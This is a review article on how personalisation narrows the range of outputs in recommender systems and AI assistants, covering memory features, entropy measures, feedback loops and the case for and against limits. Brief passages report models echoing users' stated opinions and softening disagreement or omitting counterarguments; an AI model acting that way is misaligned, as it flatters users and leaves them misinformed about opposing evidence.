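# Measuring and limiting the narrowing of outputs in personalised AI systems

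## How personalisation works and what can narrow

Personalisation means changing a system's outputs according to information about the individual user. Two people opening the same video app see different videos, and two people asking an AI assistant the same question may get different answers. Search engines, advertisers and online shops have personalised their outputs for decades. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (programs that generate text), started later. OpenAI's June 2026 product announcement, *Dreaming*, dates ChatGPT's first memory feature to April 2024.

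Personalisation lets a vegetarian get vegetarian recipes without having to ask each time. But it may also cause narrowing, a fall in the range of outputs a system gives to the same request, or to the same user over time. Critics of video and news feeds call the end state a filter bubble, in which personalised selection keeps showing a user what fits their past behaviour and hides the rest.

### Recommender systems

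A recommender system is software that selects and ranks existing items, such as videos, news or songs, for a user. It logs what each user clicked, finished, skipped or bought, and uses the log to estimate how likely this user is to respond well to each candidate item. It then sorts the candidates by that estimate and shows the top of the list. Much of the estimate is usually based on other users' behaviour. If people who watched the same ten films as this user also liked an eleventh, the system ranks the eleventh higher.

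In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) write that the usual goal of such systems is sustained user engagement, and give TikTok and Netflix as examples. They also list two persistent problems. In "cold start", a new user has no log to learn from. In preference drift, a user's tastes change but the log still reflects the old ones.

Users can click only on items the system shows them, so each round of data in the log records choices from a list that earlier data had shaped. The filter-bubble argument starts from this feedback loop.

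Narrowing is harder to spot in an assistant than in a recommender. A recommender picks items from a catalogue, so an auditor can in principle compare what a user saw with everything in it. An assistant writes its own answers, and nobody has a full list of good answers to a question like "what should I read next?" to compare them with.

### Four ways to personalise an assistant

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts personalisation methods by whether developers change the model in training or steer a finished model while it answers. Four methods matter here.

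The simplest way to personalise a model's outputs is to put a profile in the prompt, which is a stored description of the user's traits, preferences or views. The software places the profile ahead of the user's question, and the model processes the two as one text. ChatGPT's custom instructions work like this, and in July 2026 OpenAI raised their limit for paying users from 1,500 characters to 5,000 (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The model itself stays the same, so deleting the profile ends the effect. According to Xie and colleagues, this method has two weaknesses. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a fixed description becomes outdated as the user changes.

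With retrieved memory, the software saves material from past conversations and, to stay within the length limit, adds to the prompt only the pieces that seem relevant to the current question. Most of the recent experiments concern this method, and its steps are described more fully below.

Per-user fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it further on one person's data. A full copy of a large model for every user would cost too much, so researchers train something small for each user and attach it to a shared model, such as an adapter module or a "steering vector" that shifts the model's internal activity in a set direction. One person seldom supplies enough feedback to learn from. Xie and colleagues note that it often helps to group users with similar preferences. Part of what a user gets then depends on what similar people liked, as in recommender systems.

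The fourth method is a personalised reward model, which predicts how much a particular user would like an answer. Developers can use its scores to train the assistant, or to choose between candidate wordings as the assistant writes. Guan and colleagues describe a simple version in which each user has a number between −1 and 1 for each of several qualities, and each answer is rated on the same qualities. The model multiplies each of the user's numbers by the answer's matching rating and adds the results. For a user with 0.8 for practical advice and −0.4 for theory, an answer rated 0.9 for practicality and 0.2 for theory scores 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64. An answer rated 0.3 for practicality and 0.9 for theory scores 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12, so the model predicts that this user would prefer the first answer.

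Xie and colleagues' formal goal is to find, for each user, the model behaviour with the highest expected score. If one answer scores highest, the optimal assistant gives it every time, so narrowing can occur even with an accurate reward model. In practice, developers commonly add a penalty for straying far from the original model, which preserves some variety.

### From history to answer

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, a benchmark for the effect of memory on the variety of answers, reduce a memory system to a short chain:

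history → stored memory → retrieved items → answer

A writing process W turns the conversation history into a memory store, M = W(history). When the user asks a question q, a retrieval process R picks out some items from the store, r = R(M, q). The model π then produces an answer y, written y ~ π(· | q, r). The "~" means that y is drawn at random according to the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, given q and r, so the same question with the same memories can produce different answers.

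The range of outputs can narrow at any step. When the system writes a memory, it compresses a long conversation into a few sentences, and may keep a passing remark but lose its context. Retrieval commonly selects items by their similarity to the question, so whatever the user once said about a topic tends to return whenever that topic comes up. Once an item is in the prompt, the model may rely on it heavily even where the user would have been happy with something unrelated. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user who once vented about immigration and later asks for local news. With that frustration in its memory, the assistant may keep suggesting negative stories about people from abroad and pass over other local news.

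OpenAI's announcement gives a more favourable example, with two answers to a request for help with a few free days in Singapore. The answer without memory covers Marina Bay, Chinatown, Little India and a choice of gardens or beach. The answer with memory draws on the user's liking for wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. It gives a day to the bird park and the night safari, and advises against both the beach resort and a packed day of famous sights. Most people would probably prefer the plan tailored to them. But one answer with memory and one without can't show whether the range of answers shrank. Testing that would require making the same request many times under each condition and comparing the spread.

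### Who writes the memories

What an assistant stores matters more because users mostly don't choose the entries themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. The researchers searched the records for the tool that ChatGPT used to save memories and found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. They then checked the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "note that" or "save". Only 84 entries (4%) followed such a request, and the system had created the other 96% on its own.

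Keyword matching will miss some requests. The trigger words the paper gives are English, but more than 60% of the participants lived in Europe, many in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The true share of requested memories may well be above 4%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that users did not request most memories.

The content of the entries also bears on narrowing. The entries in ChatGPT's memory recorded users' desires far more often than their beliefs. With the help of a language model, Dash and colleagues classified 52% of the entries as psychological, meaning that they recorded something about the user's mental life. Of these, 73% (about 38% of all entries) recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, and 11% (about 6% of all entries) recorded beliefs.

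Most memory entries had some basis in the conversation. A language model acting as judge rated 77% as stated by the user or paraphrased from the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the system stored "User likes Nirvana." The guess is sensible, but it turns a single request, perhaps made for a friend's party, into a lasting record about the user that can affect the answer to every later question about music.

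The researchers also suggest that old memories may shape new ones. On average, 47% of the words in a memory entry appeared in the message that triggered it, and 84% appeared somewhere in the user's wider history, including earlier memories. The increase is weak evidence of this effect, because the wider history is longer and would contain more of the entry's words by chance.

The donation study predates June 2026, when OpenAI began moving ChatGPT from notes saved during a conversation to a background process that synthesises memories from many past chats. Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary may omit things. The page lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of personalisation. Nobody has repeated the study on the new system, but because that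 system is built to rely less on explicit requests, there is little reason to expect users to be writing a larger share of the memories.

### Which assistants use memory by default

For individual users of the largest assistants, memory is now mostly on unless they turn it off, with Europe as the main exception.

- **Claude.** Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives memory as on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise. Claude saves memories without a request, but leaves out politics, religion, health and similar subjects unless the user opts in.
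- **Gemini.** 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that memory of past chats was reaching free users worldwide except in Europe. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* later extended it to Britain, on by default, and Google announced the same default for Canada.
- **ChatGPT.** When free users gained memory of recent conversations in June 2025, OpenAI switched it on automatically for those who already had memory enabled, except in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, where users had to opt in. The technology site BGR described both saved memories and chat history as on by default outside Europe. OpenAI's current help page says only that features vary by plan and region.

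Anthropic's exclusion of politics and religion limits narrowing based on a stored record of the user's opinions. Outputs can still narrow around the user's taste in books or holidays, and details that no filter would catch may reveal the user's politics.

### What can narrow

"Narrowing" can mean that one person receives less varied outputs (lower within-user diversity) or that different people's outputs become more alike (lower across-user diversity). People also often use it to mean that a system reinforces a user's existing views by feeding them back. Each can happen without the others, as a small calculation shows.

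The calculation needs a measure of variety. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If answer y turns up with probability p(y), the entropy of the answers is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and its unit is the bit. An assistant that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally likely answers make 1 bit, and four make 2 bits. If one answer comes up 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, well under half of the way from no variety to four even options. Entropy therefore registers lopsidedness, which a plain count of different answers would miss.

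Suppose two users make the same request many times, and the possible answers are A and B. If both users get A half the time and B half the time, each sees 1 bit of variety, and the pooled answers also have 1 bit. If one user always gets A and the other always gets B, each sees 0 bits, but the pool still has 1 bit because half of its answers are A and half are B. If both users always get A, each sees 0 bits and the pool also has 0 bits.

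An auditor who looked only at the pool could not tell the first arrangement from the second, though the users' experience could hardly be more different. What connects the quantities is an identity:

H(Y) = H(Y|U) + I(U;Y)

Here Y is the answer and U is the user who asked, with each user counted equally. H(Y) is the variety in the pool. H(Y|U) is within-user diversity, the variety that remains once one knows who is asking, averaged over users. The mutual information, I(U;Y), measures across-user diversity, which is how much one learns about the answer by knowing the user. The variety in the pool always equals the variety that the average user sees plus the variety that comes from differences between users, because mutual information is defined as H(Y) minus H(Y|U).

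| What the two users get | Within-user, H(Y\|U) | Across-user, I(U;Y) | Pool, H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get A or B, half and half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One always A, the other always B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One gets A 90% of the time and B 10%, the other the reverse | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| One gets A or C, the other B or D, half and half | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The fourth row is closer to what a real system might do. Personalisation there has moved about half a bit of variety from what each user sees to the differences between users. As long as the pool stays the same size, each bit of difference between users reduces the variety the average user sees by one bit.

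But the pool of options can also grow, as the last row shows. If information about users leads the system to add new options C and D, each user keeps a full bit of variety while the two users' outputs differ more from each other. So personalisation does not necessarily narrow what a person sees. Whether it does in practice depends on whether the system uses its information about someone to find new things for them or to settle on one thing. The third row shows that an assistant with no personalisation can also be as narrow as possible for each user, and uniform across all of them.

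H(Y|U) is an average over users, so it can be high even when a minority of them get the same answer every time. A person who asks a question once receives one answer, whatever the entropy. The loss of variety affects them over a series of related requests, when the same stored preference influences book recommendations one week and film recommendations the next.

The identity has no term for reinforcement, because entropy does not depend on what the answers say. If a user favours rent control, an assistant that gives her ten different arguments for it, in equal proportions, scores over 3 bits even though every answer confirms her view. It would score 0 bits if it instead challenged her every time with the same argument against rent control. To detect reinforcement, a researcher has to know what the user believed beforehand and compare the answers with it. This comparison shows only whether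 the answers lean her way. To find out whether she ends up more convinced, the researcher has to ask her before and after.

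## The case that personalisation narrows and should be limited

Critics of personalisation argue that a system that keeps adapting to someone's past choices will gradually narrow what that person sees and harden their existing views. They conclude that companies or governments should limit how far personalisation goes. The argument began with newspapers, before most of the technology existed.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

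In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, predicted "the Daily Me", a newspaper whose reader picks every component in advance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about what it would mean for democracy. In an exchange with the journalist James Fallows in the New York Review of Books, Sunstein described the Daily Me as a thought experiment meant to draw attention to two things that free expression needs: encounters that people did not plan or choose, and a range of shared experiences. He added that many people were using the internet to narrow their horizons, but did not suggest that most were.

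A general-interest newspaper meets both needs almost by accident. Someone looking for the football results sees a headline about a famine, and so do a few hundred thousand other readers. In an essay in the journal Mots Pluriels, Sunstein warns that such intermediaries lose power as individuals gain control over content. A reader with no unplanned encounters has low within-user diversity, while a public with no shared experiences has high across-user diversity, so the two needs correspond to different quantities from the previous section.

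In *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, Sunstein pointed out that by 2007 readers no longer had to build a Daily Me themselves, because companies could assemble one in seconds from what "people like you" tend to like. To show what might follow, he describes a 2005 experiment in Colorado. Researchers put about 60 people into small groups, some made up of liberals from Boulder and others of conservatives from Colorado Springs. The groups discussed civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty for 15 minutes, and members gave their opinions anonymously before and after. In almost every case people ended up with more extreme views, and disagreement within the groups fell sharply.

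Sunstein offers three explanations. Like-minded people hear a lopsided set of arguments, they want the group to think well of them, and agreement makes them more confident. Lopsided arguments and growing confidence could plausibly affect someone reading a personalised feed alone, but the wish for approval applies only when other people are involved. The Colorado experiment did not use an algorithm, so it is direct evidence about like-minded groups and only indirect evidence about software. Sunstein does not treat every move to an extreme as harmful, since the antislavery and civil-rights movements also grew out of discussion among like-minded people. The danger is that people become "both confident and wrong" because they have heard too few counterarguments.

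The activist Eli Pariser gave the worry its current name in the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Readers of Negroponte's newspaper know what they left out because they chose the contents, but in a filter bubble, Pariser said in a TED talk transcribed by Digitalcast, "you don't decide what gets in", and you don't see what the filter removes. Pariser also argued that clicks are a poor guide to what people need. In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the example is that few people click on stories about the war in Afghanistan, but citizens of a country at war ought to hear about it.

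Pariser's other example in the interview is Netflix, whose software recommends a film the user will rate four stars ahead of one with an even chance of five or one. Most viewers would want the safer film on a given evening, since the riskier one averages three stars. But a viewer who is shown only safe films never finds the five-star ones, and a system that scores each recommendation separately doesn't measure that loss.

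### Kirk and colleagues' taxonomy

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, carried the argument over to language models about a year before ChatGPT had a memory feature. They expected that there might one day be as many versions of ChatGPT as users. Their taxonomy lists six risks to individuals:

- the effort of giving feedback
- addiction and over-reliance
- homogenisation and bias reinforcement
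- profiling
- treating the software as human
- loss of privacy

It adds five risks to society: unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, job losses and environmental costs.

Homogenisation, in their account, can happen at several levels. A person can come to behave more like their past self, because the model's answers increasingly resemble what they read or rated before. They can behave more like other people with similar profiles, if the model fills gaps in its data about one user with data about others. They can also drift towards the technology's defaults, for instance by picking up the model's writing style. Only this last effect would also occur without personalisation.

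Kirk and colleagues pair this risk with the benefit of usefulness, because the same adaptation produces both. They also expect society to lose common ground and polarise if many people each receive answers that confirm their own views. Much of their evidence came by analogy from recommender systems and social media, since personalised assistants barely existed at the time. The direct evidence came from models that echoed their users without any stored profile. An early web-searching model tended to accept the assumptions in a question, and models trained on human feedback tended to repeat a user's stated opinions.

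They propose letting users personalise a model only within limits set by law and by the companies that provide it. These limits might include a duty to present several viewpoints on contentious questions. The later journal version, *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment* (2024), leaves open what the limits should be and who should set them.

### The feedback loop, step by step

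Critics say personalisation narrows outputs through a feedback loop between users and recommenders, which *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes as potentially endless. Each choice updates the system's estimate of the user's interests, which changes what the system offers, and the user can then choose only from the changed list.

In a hypothetical example, a feed shows a user 100 items a day, starting with 50 about cooking and 50 about politics. She always clicks on 60% of the cooking items and 40% of the politics items. Each day after that, the feed divides its 100 items in proportion to her clicks the day before.

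| Day | Cooking shown | Politics shown | Cooking clicks | Politics clicks | All clicks | Entropy of feed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 69 | 31 | 42 | 12 | 54 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 77 | 23 | 46 | 9 | 55 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 84 | 16 | 50 | 7 | 57 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 88 | 12 | 53 | 5 | 58 | 0.52 |

She prefers cooking to politics by 3 to 2 throughout, but by day 6 the feed shows her more than 7 cooking items for every politics item, because each round multiplies the ratio by 1.5. Her log now looks like that of someone who has lost interest in politics, although she still clicks on 40% of the politics items she gets. Her total clicks have risen from 50 to 58, so a company that measures engagement would conclude that the feed is improving.

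The feed in this example makes the avoidable mistake of counting clicks without dividing them by the number of items shown. Dividing would give the correct click rates of 60% and 40% every day. But accurate estimates don't guarantee variety, either here or in a reward model. A system that always showed her whatever she was most likely to click would show her 100 cooking items and collect 60 clicks.

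The discussion so far has treated the user's interests as fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model them as changing. In their simulation, clicking on an item usually raises the user's interest in it a little, and ignoring the item lowers it. They use "filter bubble" for the system's selection of limited content and "echo chamber" for the change in the user's interest through repeated exposure. They prove that if each showing of an item, on average, raises interest that is above some level and lowers interest that is below some level, then showing the item forever drives interest in it to one extreme or the other. This condition does not hold for people who get bored with repetition, such as someone who is sick of cooking videos by the fiftieth.

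Jiang and colleagues then simulated five recommendation methods, each offering five items at a time. Every method except random selection soon concentrated on the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. The methods with perfect information narrowed their selections fastest, so more accurate prediction speeds up narrowing for a user like this one.

### When diversity collapses

In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Piao, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to find the conditions under which such a loop tips into a narrowed state, which they call an "information cocoon". They describe a user's state by the entropy of the content the user receives. According to Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, two forces lower this entropy: similarity-based matching, where the algorithm offers more of what the user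 has already seen, and positive feedback, which amplifies the matching. Two others raise it: negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and random exploration by the user.

Depending on the balance of these forces, the system ends up in diversification, a partial cocoon or a deep cocoon. The model predicts critical transitions between these states, a physics term for changes like water freezing. Near a transition, slightly stronger matching or slightly less exploration can collapse a varied feed into a few topics. If real feeds work like this, a company could strengthen personalisation several times with little visible effect, and then see a large effect from one more increase.

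The team also analysed more than 500 million records from a video service and Microsoft News. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system* reports that more than 57% of active users had lower entropy after a year. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because about half of all users would show a fall if entropy only fluctuated at random. The size of the falls therefore matters more than the number of users who had one. A comparison with similar people who used an unpersonalised feed would also help to separate the algorithm's effect from ordinary changes of taste.

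Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, give explicit equations for a related loop. A user's feed mixes posts from the accounts they follow with posts chosen by an algorithm:

h = ρu + (1 − ρ)n

Here n is the mix of topics coming from the user's network, u is the algorithm's estimate of the user's preferences, and ρ is the share of the feed that the algorithm controls. After each round the estimate moves towards r, the mix of topics the user has just shared:

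new u = αr + (1 − α)u

where α sets how fast it moves. Users in the model share any post with the same probability, whatever its topic. An early run of posts about health can therefore feed on itself even if the user has no special interest in health.

Wang and Chang ran the model on posts by members of the US Congress and measured the variety of topics that users shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no algorithm, the average was 0.57. It rose to 0.61 when the algorithm controlled about 12% of the feed, because the algorithm brought in topics that a user's network lacked. It fell back to 0.57 when the algorithm controlled about 35%, and to 0.36 when it controlled the whole feed. This supports the critics' call for limits, but it means that removing personalisation altogether could reduce variety somewhat.

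### People and models that learn from each other

Language models add a slower feedback loop, because developers train new models on data from people who have already used the old ones. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop can permanently entrench false beliefs. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, and the AI learns from the people's estimates. False beliefs can become entrenched in this model because people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it is partly based on their own beliefs.

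How much comes back depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's confidence and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Suppose 100 people each have 10 units of confidence and both weights are 0.1. The AI collects 100 × 0.1 × 10 = 100 units, and each person takes back 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, exactly as many as they put in. With any higher weights, confidence grows on every round trip even if nobody measures anything new. The threshold is therefore

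(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold, the estimates have zero probability of converging to the truth. Early errors grow, and new measurements arrive too slowly to correct them. The proof does not establish how large the final error will be.

Most language models learn from their users collectively, so in Qiu and colleagues' model everyone shares one echo chamber. They argue that tailoring models to individuals "merely shrinks the size" of the chamber, leaving one for each user, and that lock-in can occur with any number of people. Their formula allows this, but it makes lock-in much harder to reach with a single user. With weights of 0.2, 100 people sharing a model are well above the threshold of 1, since 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, while one person with a personal model reaches only 0.04. Private lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1, so either the person or the model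 must give the other's confidence more than its face value. A user who defers completely to an assistant that treats all the user's opinions as settled would come close.

The paper also reports a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four contentious topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all their opinions. Over 200 rounds the group converged near one end of the scale on every topic. However, the copies had instructions to consult the authority and update their views, and they got no new evidence about the world.

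Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 people and older versions of ChatGPT's models over a year. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. Diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. They also followed the most active 1% of users and found a negative effect on all six measures of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

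Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. Even if a feedback loop caused them, the models on the site had learned from users in general. The data are therefore evidence about an echo chamber shared across users, and don't test whether one forms around a single user.

### What assistants add

A recommender can hide an article from someone but cannot rewrite it. A conservative who seeks out a left-wing newspaper gets the left's case in its own words. If she asks an assistant that remembers her politics to summarise the newspaper, she may get a version adapted to her, so personalisation can affect even the material she chose in order to escape it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalisation, concedes that personalised models could make filter bubbles worse than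 recommenders do, because they process, analyse and synthesise information as well as helping people find it.

*When the Loop Closes* (2026) gives a reason to expect personalisation to narrow a model's outputs. A language model produces text that fits the text it has been given, which includes any stored profile of the user. Its answers will therefore tend to elaborate the user's worldview unless something counteracts it. Developers do train models against this tendency, so experiments are needed to measure how much of it remains in a finished assistant.

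The filter may also be harder to notice than the one Pariser described. An item in a news feed usually shows its publisher's name, which gives the reader a clue to its slant. An assistant's answer has the same even tone whether or not a profile shaped it. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that many people assume chatbots are neutral, and may believe an answer is objective when it mirrors their own bias. A model can cause this mistake without stating anything false, by softening its disagreement or leaving out a counterargument.

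Assistants can also generate media for a single person. Sarkar's (2026) thought experiment in *Filter Babel* describes Maya, whose podcasts, novels and television series are all generated for her alone. When a colleague mentions a documentary about Everest, she can't tell whether it is the one she saw. Even if her media were as varied as anyone's, she would lack the shared experiences that Sunstein thought a democracy needs. Sarkar concedes that personalisation could also make people harder to fool, for example through a tutor that finds conflicting evidence and targets each person's blind spots. But the same company might supply both the tutor and the entertainment, and its incentives could conflict.

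### What the position needs to be true

The case for limiting personalisation depends on outputs actually narrowing in practice. The loop shows how they could, but its behaviour depends on the assumptions made, and *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* treats narrowing as conditional and most plausible when a system mainly exploits a user's repetitive behaviour. On Twitter, Wang and Chang found that the variety of political topics people shared rose from 2014 to 2017 and then levelled off, although the platform introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016. People also retweeted far more over those years, which by itself tends to raise measured variety. For assistants, the evidence has to come from benchmarks that compare answers with and without a profile. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) proposes an index meant to capture reinforcement as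 well, combining the diversity of what users see with how closely it matches their beliefs.

The case for limits also depends on how narrowing affects people. Someone whose feed drops politics may still get political news from a newspaper, or may be glad to see less of it. Critics need experiments showing that personalised outputs change what people believe or know, and some reason to think the change is for the worse.

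Finally, models give conflicting results about which limits would work. In Piao and colleagues' model, random exploration by users pulls them out of cocoons. Jiang and colleagues found that random exploration by the system can speed up the decline, because it helps the system find the most habit-forming items. They recommend a steady supply of new items and a cap on how often any one item appears. The right strength of personalisation probably also varies between platforms. In Wang and Chang's main simulation, an algorithm that controlled half the feed would reduce variety. But when they fitted the model to Twitter's data, they estimated that the algorithm's share had reached about half by 2018 and that it was still increasing variety.

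## The case that users choose for themselves and that unpersonalised models narrow more

Some researchers on recommender systems argue that people narrow their own range when left alone, and that recommendations can slow this down. Some researchers on language models argue that an assistant that ignores who is asking gives everyone much the same answers, so personalisation is part of the solution. Both groups dispute critics' assumption that people would see more variety without personalisation.

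### What people watch when they ignore recommendations

People's tastes can narrow without any software, so a fair test of a recommender compares people who follow its recommendations with people who see them but don't follow them.

Nguyen and colleagues (2014) made this comparison on MovieLens, a University of Minnesota site that recommends films based on users' ratings. Communications of the ACM reports that the data covered 17 years. The researchers measured how similar two films were with the "tag genome", which describes a film's content using tags written by users. They dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn the user's taste, and the next three months of ratings, when people may still be rating films they saw before joining. They then divided each user's remaining ratings into blocks of 10. The "following" group was users who took recommendations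 in at least half of their blocks, and the "ignoring" group was users who never took any.

The films that users rated grew more alike over time in both groups, and so did the films that MovieLens recommended. But users who followed the recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them. In their abstract, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues describe the narrowing of the recommendations as slight and add that people who took them gave higher ratings. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is "the natural state of developing preferences" and that a recommender can help counteract it.

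Nguyen's explanation to Communications of the ACM was that people don't like to risk an unfamiliar film. Someone who enjoyed one submarine thriller can guess that the next will be decent, but has no idea about a Korean romance. A recommendation gives them some information about the romance, which makes it less of a gamble. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar simulated how users decide and found the same pattern. Their simulated users each consumed increasingly similar items even with no recommender. Recommendations eased this, but also made users more like one another.

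The best argument for leaving people to choose is that, if users cause most of the narrowing themselves, a rule against personalisation would remove a source of new suggestions without removing the cause. It would also override a choice that may suit them, since a reader who wants only detective novels has not obviously lost anything.

The MovieLens evidence is suggestive, but users chose for themselves whether to follow or ignore the recommendations. A curious person may be more likely both to try recommendations and to keep watching varied films, so the recommendations may not have caused the difference between the two groups. Users who ignored the recommendations were also still exposed to personalisation, since they used the same site and could see its suggestions. And MovieLens is a research site where people rate films deliberately, which is quite different from a video feed that logs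 every second of viewing.

Studies on other platforms have found that personalisation narrows what people consume. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study by Ge and colleagues that split users as Nguyen had. Among users who followed recommendations, personalisation increasingly reinforced existing clusters in what they clicked on. As in Nguyen's study, users sorted themselves into the groups, which weakens the comparison. But a randomised experiment on Spotify, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), also found that personalisation reduced the variety each user consumed. So recommendations can widen a person's range, but the MovieLens result doesn't establish that they usually do.

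### A weaker filter bubble without a wider range

Even where recommendations appear to weaken filter bubbles, each person may not be seeing a broader range of items. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) distinguished weaker filter bubbles from broader individual consumption by placing the genre of every item on a number line. Their intra-user diversity, a version of within-user diversity, is the variance of the genres one person consumes, averaged over all users. Their inter-user diversity, a version of across-user diversity, is the variance of users' average genres. When everyone consumes the same number of items, the two add up to the variance of the whole pool, much as the two entropy terms did earlier.

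Anwar and colleagues then define two effects:

filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

homogeneity = 1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)

Suppose inter-user diversity is 4 and intra-user diversity is 6. The filter bubble effect is 4/6, or 0.67. If a recommender then pulls everyone towards the same popular genres, so that inter-user diversity drops to 1 while intra-user diversity stays at 6, the effect falls by three quarters, to 0.17. But the average person's range has not changed, and homogeneity has risen from 0.14 to 0.16.

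Something close to this happened in their simulation. A thousand users each picked one item per round for 100 rounds, from a catalogue that began with 10 items and gained five every round. A user's benefit from an item was its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favourite genre. Users had only a rough impression of either, so they combined it with what the recommender told them. The researchers ran each of seven recommenders 15 times. One of the seven told users nothing and served as the baseline.

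| What the recommender tells users | Across-user diversity | Within-user diversity |
|---|---|---|
| True genre of each item | higher | lower |
| True quality of each item | lower | higher |
| True genre and true quality | higher | lower |
| What others consumed (three versions) | much lower | about the same |

Users who knew the genres stayed close to their own tastes. Users who knew only the quality ventured further, because a very good film can be worth watching even in a genre they don't much like. This supports the view that people narrow their own choices, since nobody hid anything from the users with full information, who could find what they wanted.

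The bottom row covers recommenders that learn from past behaviour, as most real ones do. Most simulated users had tastes near the middle of the line, so items there were consumed most, which made them look better to everybody else. The range widened for users with unusual tastes and narrowed for users with mainstream tastes, and on average these changes roughly cancelled out. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Salganik and colleagues that found a similar effect among real listeners. The gap between hits and flops grew when people could see how popular each song was.

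One of the three versions showed everyone the same count of how often others had consumed an item, so it was hardly personalised and its results are about popularity. Of the other two, one gave more weight to people with similar histories and the other combined both signals, and they had much the same results.

Anwar and colleagues also designed two recommenders that widened the average user's range. One highlights the most popular items within each genre, without personalisation, and made users more alike. The other promotes niche items and made users less alike. Whether a recommender widens or narrows users' range therefore depends a good deal on what it recommends, and personalisation is only part of that. But the simulated users' tastes never change, so the model can't be used to test whether repeated exposure alters what people like.

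### The same answers for everyone

The argument about language models starts with their training, in which people compare pairs of answers, developers pool the choices to train a reward model, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score highly. Cristina Gârbacea, in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, compares the result to making one size of shoe for everybody. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained to maximise the average score will give all of them direct answers.

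The best-known evidence that models converge comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and put them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then computed the cosine similarity of pairs of answers, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

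Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen gave the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Users who switch to a rival assistant for fresh ideas may therefore get similar answers.

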